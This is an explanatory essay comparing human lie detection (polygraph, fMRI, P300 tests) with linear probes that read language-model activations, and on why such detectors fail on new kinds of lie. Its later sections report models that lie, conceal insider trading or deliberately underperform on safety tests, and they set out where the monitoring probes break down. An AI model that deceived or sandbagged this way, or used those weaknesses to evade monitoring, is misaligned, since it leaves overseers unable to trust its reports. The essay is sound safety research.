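# Lie detectors and brain scans as evidence, and what their record implies for reading AI internals

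## How internal states are read in people and in AI models

An internal reading is an inference about a mental or computational state, based on a measurement inside a person or machine and not on words or conduct alone. The best-known instrument is the polygraph, which records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers questions. From the late 1980s, researchers also used scalp electrodes and, later, brain scanners. In recent years, researchers have begun to take similar readings of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, by training small classifiers on the numbers a network computes while producing an answer.

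Someone has to decide how much weight to give a reading of a person's or a model's internal state. At the end of 2009, the defence in a child-protection hearing offered brain scans by a company called No Lie MRI to show that a parent accused of sexual abuse was honest in denying it. The scans were never entered into evidence (Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, 2013, *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*). An AI developer could soon offer similar evidence about a model. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give an example of a claim that a safety argument might need, which is that there is at least a 95 per cent probability that a certain model does not believe it has a certain goal. They call this the "strong hope" for lie detectors and say it is well beyond current methods. Whether they are right depends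 largely on how the detectors work.

### The polygraph and its questions

The polygraph's sensors detect arousal, so the examiner has to use questions to link that arousal to lying. In the comparison-question test, the most common technique worldwide, the examiner starts with an interview of half an hour to two hours or more, partly to choose questions that suit the person. The test includes relevant questions about the matter under investigation, such as a particular burglary, and comparison questions about general misdeeds, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" In the probable-lie version, the examiner sets up the comparison questions so that an innocent person will answer no and most likely be lying. In the directed-lie version, the examiner tells the person to deny something almost everyone has done, such as lying before the age of twenty.

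According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the theory is that innocent people react more to the comparison questions and guilty people react more to the relevant ones. In some versions of the test, the examiner rates each bodily signal on a seven-point scale, adds up the ratings and compares the total with a fixed threshold. Examiners compare each person's reactions with that same person's other reactions because people differ in their resting physiology and in how strongly they react, so the raw size of a reaction means nothing by itself.

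The test therefore depends on the comparison questions worrying an innocent suspect at least as much as the accusation does, which is far from obvious. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, objects that no bodily response is specific to deception, and that in a real police inquiry "Did you do it?" arouses honest suspects and liars alike.

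The concealed information test can use the same sensors, but it is designed to detect recognition rather than lying. Investigators need details of the crime that only they and the people present could know. They present the suspect with one true detail among several false ones (usually four), such as possible ways into a burgled house, and the suspect answers no to each. An innocent person cannot tell which detail is true, but someone who recognises it tends to show a stronger orienting response to it, which is the body's ordinary reaction to anything significant.

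This lets the examiner calculate the risk of a false alarm beforehand. With five alternatives, an innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the true item, and a one in 15,625 chance of doing so on all of six independent questions. Ben-Shakhar considers this the only physiological method properly grounded in research and theory, yet only Japan uses it routinely. The calculation no longer holds if the details leak through the press or the interrogation, and a bystander who saw the burglary would recognise the window too. The method also needs a specific incident, so it can't be used to screen employees for unknown acts of espionage.

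### Blood oxygen and brain waves

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a strong magnetic field to distinguish blood that carries oxygen from blood that has given it up. When neurons in a region become active, fresh blood flows in, and the signal changes a second or two later. The scanner can locate that change to within millimetres, but it measures blood rather than the neurons themselves. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* (Opancina, Sebek and Janjic, 2024) points out that other processes that act on the blood vessels can interfere with the signal.

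One map of blood oxygen reveals little, so researchers scan people while they lie and while they tell the truth, then subtract the second map from the first. The result includes every difference between the two conditions, even if the lies just took longer to think up or came with different pictures on the screen. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen report that several studies found a network of frontal and parietal regions more active during lying, while the opposite subtraction usually found no regions more active during truth-telling. Most neuroscientists conclude that lying takes extra effort, but so do many honest activities. The subtraction also pools many lies, and often many people, so it shows what the lies have in common rather than the activity behind any single answer.

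Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, which pick up the summed signals of large groups of neurons firing together. The P300 is a positive wave in the EEG that appears roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after a stimulus. *A comment on Farwell (2012)* describes how researchers usually produce it. They show a sequence of items from two categories, one of them rare, and the rare items produce a larger wave.

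The P300, a brain response to rare and meaningful items, is very well suited to the concealed information test. *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol* gives typical proportions for a test about stolen jewellery: the stolen necklace appears in 15 per cent of trials, comparable pieces in 70 per cent, and a target in the remaining 15 per cent. The target requires a different response, mainly to keep the person attentive. The necklace is rare and meaningful to the thief, but to anyone else it is like the other jewellery. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments) that Ben-Shakhar reviews put the average effect at 2.55 standard deviations for the P300 and 0.88 for heart rate. Both effects are large, but one laboratory produced 80 per cent of the P300 studies, and all the experiments were done in laboratories with volunteers who had nothing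 at stake.

### Activations and probes

A language model breaks text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands, called activations. Most of the studies here read the residual stream, a running list that every layer adds to. Blood oxygen is a stand-in for neural activity, whereas activations are the numbers the model uses to compute its next word. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record them exactly and as often as they like.

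A linear probe turns the list into a single score:

score = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. One multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. Researchers leave the model untouched and adjust only w and b, until examples labelled as lies score high and examples labelled as honest score low. The usual procedure is logistic regression, in which, as *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) writes it, an S-shaped function converts the score into a probability of deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible: the average over all examples of log(1 + e^(−y·score)), with y equal to +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. A confident mistake adds a lot to that average and a confident correct answer adds almost nothing.

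A cruder probe can be built without this fitting, by setting w to the average activations on deceptive replies minus the average on honest ones. The fMRI researchers used the same subtraction, and it raises the same worry here, that the two sets of examples may have differed in something besides honesty.

Deciding which statements to label as lies is hard. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false, so they need evidence of what the model believes. To train one of their probes, they asked models which country a famous city is in and instructed them to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral instruction. Then they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message, threw out cases where an honest model falsely confessed,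 and trained the probe on the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer.

Researchers also have to choose which layers and tokens to read. Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found that probes performed near chance in early layers, best in the middle ones and slightly worse towards the end. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) trained one classifier per layer, kept the layer that did best on a separate dataset, and averaged the scores over every token of a reply. The *Telling FIBS* probes read six layers at set depths, from 30 to 90 per cent of the way through the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies value conflicts rather than lies, takes its reading at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to respond.

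When a probe has far more weights than training examples, some setting of w will almost always sort those examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. *From Behavior to Mechanism* had 8,192 activations per example and only 100 examples, so it measured accuracy only on examples the probe had not trained on. It then reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels, to get the scores that a real result has to beat.

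Turning a score into a verdict requires a threshold. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that 1 per cent of a model's replies to a standard set of everyday instructions would exceed it. How the threshold is set can greatly change the reported results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 per cent.

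Researchers first used probes as a diagnostic, to find out what information a network holds and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the later shift to using them as safety monitors, whose output people act on.

### From the signal to the state

In all of these methods, someone measures a signal, infers a state from it, and bases a decision on that state. The National Research Council divides this process into smaller steps for the polygraph: lying must cause a distinctive psychological state, the state must produce particular bodily changes, the instrument must record those changes, the scoring must keep the part of them that relates to deception, and the examiner must interpret the score correctly. The recording is rarely the problem. In Popular Science's *Polygraph tests don't work as lie detectors and they never have*, the psychologist John Synnott says the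 polygraph always works, since all it does is measure physiological output. Recordings of activations are better still, so nearly all the risk is in inferring the state from them.

*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) analyses reverse inference, the step that usually fails. Experiments establish that a certain brain region becomes active when people engage in some mental process. Reverse inference concludes from activity in that region that the process is under way. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and it would be valid only if nothing else activated the region, but something else nearly always does. In an example from *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention, so an active amygdala does not prove fear.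 Similarly, activity in the frontal and parietal network does not show that a person is lying. The polygraph has the same problem, because stress, anger and the fear of a false accusation can produce the same responses as lying.

Poldrack's point holds for any observable data, so it applies to probes too. A probe learns to separate lies from whatever its trainers supplied as non-lies, and nothing in training teaches it to ignore a state that was missing from both sets of examples. Role-play is an obvious candidate. A model playing a character with false beliefs will produce false sentences, but it is doubtful that these are lies under the definition above. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on such personas. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the general problem that a decoder may pick up features that merely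 correlate with the target, which neuroscientists know from their own decoding models.

A probe can extract information that the system itself does not use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad stretches of the visual system, though only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Language models likewise encode properties of a sentence that their task does not require. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or altering the information and checking whether behaviour changes as expected. Whether the model uses the information matters a great deal for a claim about what it believes. It may not matter much for an alarm that only has to flag lying, since a correlate of lying is good enough for as long as the correlation lasts.

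### Counting the errors

Some researchers took Poldrack to have shown that every reverse inference is invalid. *When fixing problems kills personal development* rejects that conclusion as too pessimistic. Poldrack himself measured how strong the evidence for one such inference is. Using a database of 3,222 brain-imaging comparisons, he counted how often a patch of Broca's area, a region long associated with language, was active in language tasks and in other tasks.

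| | Language task | Other task |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

Activity in the region can be treated as a test for language. The test flags 166 of 869 real cases, a true positive rate of 19 per cent, and wrongly flags 199 of 2,353 negative cases, a false positive rate of 8.5 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the factor by which a positive result should multiply the odds. That factor is about 2.3, which is weak evidence by the usual convention. Someone who thought language as likely as not before the scan should think it 69 per cent likely afterwards. Poldrack got stronger evidence by shrinking the region. A cube 4 millimetres wide gave a factor of 4.5, while one 40 millimetres wide gave only 1.7. He also recommends behavioural evidence that makes the process more probable to begin with.

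The base rate is how common the condition is among the cases tested, here 869 of 3,222, or 27 per cent. At that rate, only 166 of the 365 positives are really language tasks, which gives a positive predictive value of 45 per cent. This value falls as the condition gets rarer, even if the test stays the same, so when lies are rare most alarms can be false.

Plain accuracy is misleading for a related reason. The Broca's area test gets 72 per cent of the 3,222 comparisons right, but always answering "not language" would get 73 per cent right. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of negative cases that the test correctly classifies as negative). The test's balanced accuracy is 0.55, where chance is 0.5. Error rates are also among the Daubert factors that US federal judges use to decide whether scientific evidence is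 reliable enough to admit.

All these figures depend on a threshold, but the AUROC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still classify cases poorly. On models trained to lie, Cooney and colleagues measured a median AUROC of 0.75 and a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 for one established type of probe. The probe scored lies above honest replies more often than not, but its threshold had been set on everyday replies and was wrong for these models.

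## Brain-scan studies of people told to lie

To score a lie detector, researchers have to know which answers are lies. The easiest way is to tell people when to lie, as researchers do in most fMRI experiments on deception. A volunteer steals an object or receives a playing card, then answers yes-or-no questions in the scanner, lying about one thing and telling the truth about another. The researchers usually promise a small sum, such as $20 or $50, to anyone whose lies go undetected.

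Daniel Langleben, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran an early experiment in 2002 in which volunteers tried to hide information. Robinson reports in *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* (2004) that five areas of their brains were intensely active when they did this but not when they told the truth. Wide press coverage led to talk of scanners at airports, but Langleben was wary. He told Robinson that a working detector would take at least ten years, even with an effort like the Manhattan Project, and that the attempt could well fail completely. One problem was that subtle changes in the wording of a question could change which areas responded.

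Other laboratories found similar patterns. *Functional MRI-based lie detection* (Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2014) adds the anterior cingulate cortex to the frontal and parietal regions. The agreement is loose, and Ben-Shakhar points out that even experiments with similar procedures failed to replicate each other fully. The patterns were also averages over groups of people, whereas lie detection requires judging one person at a time.

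### Picking out the lie in one person

In *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2005) tried to identify which of two objects a person was lying about. Each participant stole either a ring or a watch, hid it in a locker and then denied taking either. In the scanner, they answered neutral questions and questions about the ring, the watch and minor wrongdoing. The researchers subtracted the activity during neutral questions from the activity during ring questions, and did the same for the watch. They then counted the active voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) in three regions, and judged the person to be lying about whichever object produced more.

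The team developed this rule on 30 people, and it was right for 93 per cent of them. It was then right for 28 of 31 new people, or 90 per cent. Kozel, Laken and colleagues (2009), in *Replication of Functional MRI Detection of Deception*, repeated the experiment in another city on another scanner and got 25 of 29 right, or 86 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 68 to 96). The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether Kozel knew which object each person had taken. This probably matters little, because software did nearly all the analysis and Laken, who never met the participants, reached identical verdicts. Laken also ran a company that had licensed the method.

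The team deserves credit for the replication, since Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen say that researchers very rarely repeat a brain-imaging experiment exactly. But the percentages are easy to overinterpret. Every participant lied about one of two objects, and the scan only had to show which one, so guessing would have been right half the time. No participant was innocent, so the experiments cannot provide a false positive rate. The stolen object was also the one the person had just handled and hidden, so memory or attention could have made it stand out, with or without a lie.

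*Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods* (Davatzikos, Ruparel and colleagues, 2005) used a classifier instead of a count of voxels. The 22 volunteers, all male students, each received an envelope containing $20, the five of clubs and the seven of spades. One researcher told each volunteer to admit to having one card and deny having the other, and said he could keep the money only if he hid which card he was lying about. A second researcher, at the scanner, told him to answer everything truthfully, so he at least had someone to deceive.

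The classifier used the average activity in 560 cubes of brain, each 16 millimetres wide. Unlike a linear probe, it could draw a curved boundary between lies and truths. The researchers trained it on 21 volunteers and tested it on the remaining one, using one image that averaged all his lies and one that averaged all his truths. They repeated this for every volunteer. It classified 39 of the 44 images correctly (88.6 per cent), with a true positive rate of 90.9 per cent and a false positive rate of 13.6 per cent. On images of single answers, its accuracy was 87.9 per cent, compared with 65.6 per cent for a linear classifier. This second test was easier because the training data included most of the same volunteer's other answers.

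These results may reflect the difference between yes and no answers rather than between truth and lies. Volunteers pressed one button to say that they had a card and another to say that they did not, so every truthful answer about the two critical cards was a yes and every lie was a no. Yes was also the right response to only 24 of the 240 cards shown. A classifier that had learned to distinguish a rare yes from a common no would have scored just as well. The response times are consistent with this explanation. Volunteers took 806 milliseconds on average to tell the truth and 717 to lie, though one would expect lies to take longer if lying took more effort.

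### What happened to innocent participants

A more realistic experiment had much worse results. Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime*, randomly assigned volunteers to commit a mock crime or not. The guilty group damaged and stole compact discs containing incriminating video footage, and picked up an envelope from a researcher. The innocent group did neither. In the scanner, everyone had to claim that they had picked up the envelope and had not sabotaged the footage, so the guilty group lied about the sabotage and the innocent group lied about the envelope.

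The volunteers also took the ring-and-watch test to check whether the method worked on them. It worked on 25 of 36, a clearly lower rate than in the earlier experiments. The software produced a result about the sabotage for 24 of those 25.

| | Judged to be lying about the sabotage | Judged truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 9 | 0 |
| Innocent | 10 | 5 |

The true positive rate was 100 per cent and the false positive rate was 67 per cent. A positive result should therefore multiply the odds of guilt by only 1.5, less than the factor of 2.3 for Broca's area and language. The scan correctly classified 14 of the 24 people, all of whom it had already classified correctly in an earlier test. Calling everyone innocent would have been correct for 15. Only nine of the people were guilty, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true positive rate goes down to about 66 per cent.

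The scan might still help to clear suspects, since all five people it classified as truthful were innocent. But it would clear only a third of innocent people, and five people are far too few to show that it never clears guilty people.

In the replication paper, Kozel and Laken suggest some reasons for the drop. To save scanner time, the sabotage experiment left out the questions about minor wrongdoing, and they think this made the test less powerful. By the ring-and-watch test, the participants may also have been tired, and they had no money at stake. These explanations may account for the lower ring-and-watch score, but they fit the sabotage verdicts less well. All ten mistakes were false accusations, and a test that was merely short of data should have missed some guilty people too. Perhaps questions about sabotage provoke a stronger response than questions about an envelope, in guilty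 and innocent people alike.

### Recognition tests with electrodes

Researchers who study the P300 brain wave have taken care to give innocent participants an experience comparable to that of guilty ones. In *Exploring time- and frequency- dependent functional connectivity and brain networks during deception* (2016), every participant opened a safe and memorised the jewellery inside. The safe held one jewel for innocent participants and two for guilty participants, who stole one of them. The stolen jewel became the critical item in the guilty participants' test. For each innocent participant, the researchers chose the critical item at random from the five jewels they had not seen. In *Belief or disbelief in feedback influences the detection efficiency of the feedback concealed information test* (2022), 24 guilty participants stole a ring from an envelope, and 28 innocent ones visited the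 same room without stealing anything.

Ben-Shakhar reviews a pooled P300 effect of 2.55 standard deviations. If the scores of guilty and innocent people follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the two averages would misclassify about 10 per cent of each group. For heart rate, where the effect is 0.88 standard deviations, such a threshold would misclassify about 33 per cent. So under laboratory conditions the P300 looks considerably more accurate than the fMRI sabotage test, at least for innocent people.

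Kraft and Giordano (2017), in *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, note that P300s occur in a range of situations that have little in common except that something violated the person's expectations. A strong P300 in response to a picture of a stolen ring therefore does not show by itself that the person stole it.

fMRI can also be used to detect recognition. In one direct comparison with the polygraph, 28 volunteers secretly wrote down a number from 3 to 8, and experts tried to identify it from fMRI scans or polygraph charts. Opancina and colleagues report that the fMRI experts were 24 per cent more likely to succeed. As with the ring and the watch, everyone was hiding something, so the comparison could not measure how often either method would wrongly implicate someone with nothing to hide.

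### Effort, obedience and selfishness

A person told to lie about a particular card must also remember which card it is, notice when it appears, and suppress the obvious answer, while obeying the researcher. Any of these, or the effort of doing them together, could produce the brain activity that researchers attribute to deception.

Some evidence suggests that the frontal regions contribute to lying. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen describe experiments in which researchers stimulated parts of the frontal lobe through the skull. In one, this slowed false answers, and in another it made people better at lying. These experiments provide causal evidence, while fMRI provides only correlations, but a region can be necessary for lying and for many honest activities too. Effort may also not indicate the same thing in everyone. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds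 by improving the validity of fMRI-based neural prediction*, cite an experiment in which cognitive control made cheaters more honest and made honest people more likely to cheat.

In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, a volunteer in the scanner sees two ways of dividing money with another player, for example $10 for the volunteer and $7 for the other player, or the reverse. The other player must choose between them without seeing the amounts, relying on the volunteer's message. In the deception task, the message is a factual claim, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", so recommending the selfish option, which gives the volunteer more, means lying. In the control task, the volunteer can say only "I prefer that you choose option A", which the researchers treat as neither true nor false. The two tasks are otherwise the same, including the payoffs. Nobody told the volunteers when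 to lie. They recommended the selfish option in 54.6 per cent of deception trials and 61.9 per cent of control trials, so some seem to have been willing to be selfish but not to lie.

The researchers analysed 33 people, after excluding seven who made nearly the same choice every time in at least one task. They trained a predictor on the deception trials of 32 people, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this for all 33. Given the average scan of a person's lies and the average scan of their truths, the predictor identified which was which for 78.8 per cent of people. On single answers, its AUROC was only 0.566.

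They then ran the same predictor on the control task, which involved no lying. It distinguished selfish choices from generous ones for 69.7 per cent of people, and on single choices its AUROC was 0.554. Neither result differed significantly from the corresponding result for lies. When the researchers mixed lies with selfish choices from the control task, the predictor could not tell them apart. Much of what it had learned to detect was therefore selfishness, or something that goes along with it, such as weighing a gain or feeling uneasy about taking it.

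Lee and colleagues compare the predictor to a pregnancy test, which measures a hormone rather than pregnancy. The test works very well in the general population but would do badly in a group where many people had cancers that raise the same hormone. The predictor's accuracy also depends on who or what is in the comparison group, and testing it only on lies and truths would never have exposed this problem.

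The team tried to remove the selfishness signal. Their predictor is a weighted sum, as a linear probe is, with one weight for each voxel. Call the list of weights b. The researchers also computed a list C, which records how strongly the activity in each voxel goes with selfish choices in the control task. If b·C is positive, the predictor's score tends to be higher for selfish choices. They therefore subtracted from b the part of it that points in the same direction as C:

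corrected b = b − λ × (C·b ÷ C·C) × C

If λ is 1, the product of the corrected b and C is zero, and the score no longer varies with selfishness in the data used to compute C. The researchers adjusted λ so that this would also hold for people whose data they had left out. They call the method dual-goal tuning because the predictor has to both detect lies and fail on the control task.

| AUROC on single choices | Original predictor | Corrected predictor |
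|---|---|---|
| Lies against truths | 0.566 | 0.560 |
| Selfish against generous choices, with no lies | 0.554 | about chance |
| Lies against selfish choices with no lie | about chance | 0.533 |

Simpler remedies did not work. Deleting the voxels that responded to selfishness also deleted much of the signal for lying, because the two overlap. Retraining the predictor with every choice in the control task labelled as a truth removed the selfishness signal, but only by making the predictor worse at detecting lies. After dual-goal tuning, activity in the superior frontal gyrus still predicted lies, but activity in some other regions no longer did, including the left occipital pole, a visual area.

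This suggests that the brain activity contains something more closely tied to lying than selfishness is. The signal is very weak, though, and it may not be deception. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that only the deception task required people to work out whether a message was true, and the predictor could be detecting that. The method can also remove only confounds for which someone has designed a control task. The formula isn't specific to brains, so researchers could apply the same correction to a linear probe, with the same limitation.

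These figures also suggest that the scans are less accurate than the 90 per cent reported in 2005. According to Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, people are about 54 per cent accurate at judging whether a stranger is lying. An AUROC of 0.566 is a different measure, but for a single answer the scanner does not seem much better than an onlooker.

### Lies that people choose to tell

Letting people decide whether to lie makes an experiment more realistic but also makes the lies more varied. Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (*The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, 2015) let participants choose and found activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, a region often linked to thinking about what other people believe. Such activity makes sense for a lie intended to mislead someone, but the region may be less important when a person denies having a playing card because they were instructed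 to.

*Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies* (2021) examined lies that benefited both the liar and someone else. People told the same lies for different reasons, but activity patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex varied with how selfish their motives were. If this is right, a detector trained on lies told for money might miss a lie told to protect a friend.

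*The role of conflict processing mechanism in deception responses* (2022), an EEG experiment, gave students a more convincing reason to lie. Two teachers whom the students knew took them to a laboratory, told them about a supposedly confidential experiment there, and asked them to deny knowing the place or the teachers if questioned. The students would earn credit for keeping the secret. Later they took what appeared to be a survey about research at the college. The researchers excluded from the analysis the four of 33 students who did not lie. The other students' lies were more lifelike than denials about a playing card, but people in authority had still requested them.

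Fear of being caught also changes the signal. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013) had volunteers commit a mock theft and questioned them in a scanner, telling them at some points that a lie detector was on and at others that it was off. In some regions, activity increased during lies only when the volunteers believed the detector could catch them. A detector that relied on those regions would be less likely to catch a liar who doubted it worked.

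None of these experiments involved a serious penalty. In the ring-and-watch replication, every participant received the extra $50 whatever the scan showed, and Kozel and Laken warn that the results might differ for someone facing prison or a large financial loss. Experiments with instructed lies can show a measurable difference between certain false answers and certain true ones in healthy, cooperative volunteers. A criminal suspect decides whether to lie and what to say, may have rehearsed the story for months, and may fear being disbelieved even when telling the truth. The accuracy rates from these experiments therefore can't be assumed to hold for suspects.

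## Studies of language models told or trained to lie

The first lie detectors for language models came from experiments much like those with playing cards and stolen rings. Researchers prompt a model to lie or to be honest, then train a classifier to separate the two sets of replies. They can easily collect and label thousands of instructed lies. But a model that lies on request is also following an instruction, as the volunteers in the scanner were, and the classifier may detect that instead of the lie.

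### Probes for an intention to deceive

Much later work starts from the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train it. Researchers write a simple statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, into the model's reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the training data includes "The blue whale is the" but ends before the sentence becomes true or false.

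Both copies contain the same words, so this design avoids the problem in the playing-card study, where every lie was a "no" and every truth a "yes". But the probe learns to recognise an instruction to deceive, so it will be useful only if a model that deceives without being told to has similar activations.

The probe apparently worked in some cases, with an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test, although its threshold later needed correcting. It also raised false alarms on honest replies, and in later tests it often flagged fiction and role-play. When Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC was only 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own knowledge. More often than not, the probe gave honest replies higher deception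 scores than deceptive ones.

To find out what makes such a probe work, they trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, statements, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7 per cent, and the statements and tokens even less. On a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0 per cent. This is similar to Langleben's finding that small changes in the wording of a question changed which brain areas responded.

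The team then wrote 57 new pairs of instructions with the help of another model, some aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The usual pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets, and the best single replacement raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test results, so it shows what might be possible rather than what a user would get. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and pick a probe to match. This is sensible advice for a company with a specific concern, but it helps less in an investigation where nobody knows whether there is a lie or what kind to expect.

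An older detector also turned out to measure something broader than lying. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi et al., 2023) describes asking a model unrelated yes-or-no questions after its reply, then using a classifier on the answers to judge whether the reply was a lie. The classifier's output correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the probability that the model would lie in its later replies. The detector could therefore flag a model that had been prompted to lie but had not yet said anything false, and miss one that had lied once but would not lie again. Detecting a disposition to lie might be useful to a safety team, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular answer was a lie.

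### Lies of other kinds

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test whether detectors work on lies unlike those in their training data. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies that four models generated, in seven datasets. Probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions had balanced accuracy near chance on most of the datasets.

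A badly placed threshold could be the cause, so the AUROCs matter too. *Beyond Liars' Bench* gives them for Mistral Small 3.1 in four of the settings. The figures below are from logistic regression probes that read activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. The last column is for probes trained on half of each setting's own examples and tested on the other half, using activations taken just after the question "Was your last response deceptive?"

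| Setting | What counts as a lie | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Giving a false description of itself, such as claiming to be human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Giving a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it can answer | 0.31 | 0.82 |
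| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The first probe did well only in the convincing game, where the prompt tells the model to deceive the user. In the harm-pressure settings, where the model lies without being told to, the probe ranked most lies as more honest than the honest replies. The last column shows that the activations did contain information that separated the lies, which a probe could find with labelled examples from the same setting. But an investigator who had such examples would already know which replies were lies.

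Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, found a similar gap with small neural networks as probes. Probes trained on instructed lies had an average AUROC of 0.99 on new instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds. Increasing the training set from 100 to 3,000 transcripts made them better at detecting instructed lies but, on average, slightly worse at detecting the others. The probes probably learned more about that one kind of lie from the extra data. Probes given the text of the question and reply instead of activations had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.91 on instructed lies, depending on the model. A high score on instructed lies is therefore weak evidence that a detector has found anything that only activations could reveal.

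When a model lies about knowing the answer to a hazardous question, it usually gives some version of "I do not know". Llama 3.3 70B did so in 125 of its 139 lies, and Al Zami and colleagues point out that merely checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. They therefore looked at replies that consisted only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." The model did know the answer in 78 of these cases and did not in 112.

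They first tried detectors based on role-play, using the difference between the model's average activations when playing deceptive characters and when playing honest ones. On the identical sentences, these detectors did no better in Llama than randomly chosen weights. The detectors had mostly been responding to the words of a denial.

A different subtraction worked better. The team took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places, and wrote the same denial after each. The difference between the average activations for the two sets should reflect whether the model knows the answer. This difference separated false denials from honest ones in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. Like the concealed information test, the method tests for knowledge rather than lying. It applies only to lies about whether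 the model knows something, and the team had borrowed the question format and the denial from the benchmark itself.

None of these detectors would be safe to rely on alone. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors on four models, with thresholds set so that 1 per cent of honest answers in each dataset would raise an alarm. None of the detectors caught half of the lies in any of the models.

### Truth, obedience and likelihood

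Probes that fail on new kinds of lie have presumably learned something that correlated with lying in their training data. In an early example, which Natarajan and colleagues recount, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones misclassified negated versions of the same statements. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Maximilian von Klinski and colleagues looked for other such confounds.

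They first had three models answer 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once playing a character who would get the answer wrong, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. This produced 8,916 replies, half honest and half false. The first author checked every question by hand to confirm that all three models had adopted the character and had answered correctly as an assistant.

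On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight earlier probes they tested had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false reply followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and every true one followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The team removed this clue by placing both replies after the flat-earther prompt, as if the model had given each in character. The AUROC of the Did-You-Lie probe, which Cooney and colleagues had trained on a model's answers to "did you lie?", then fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The same probe scored 0.991 when both replies followed the assistant prompt, so pasting in a reply that the model had not written does not by itself explain the drop.

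The researchers then built three tests in which the true answer and the suspected confound pull in opposite directions.

The likelihood test is a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds of mostly wrong answers, the model is far more likely to answer incorrectly than correctly. A probe that treats probable answers as honest will therefore fail.

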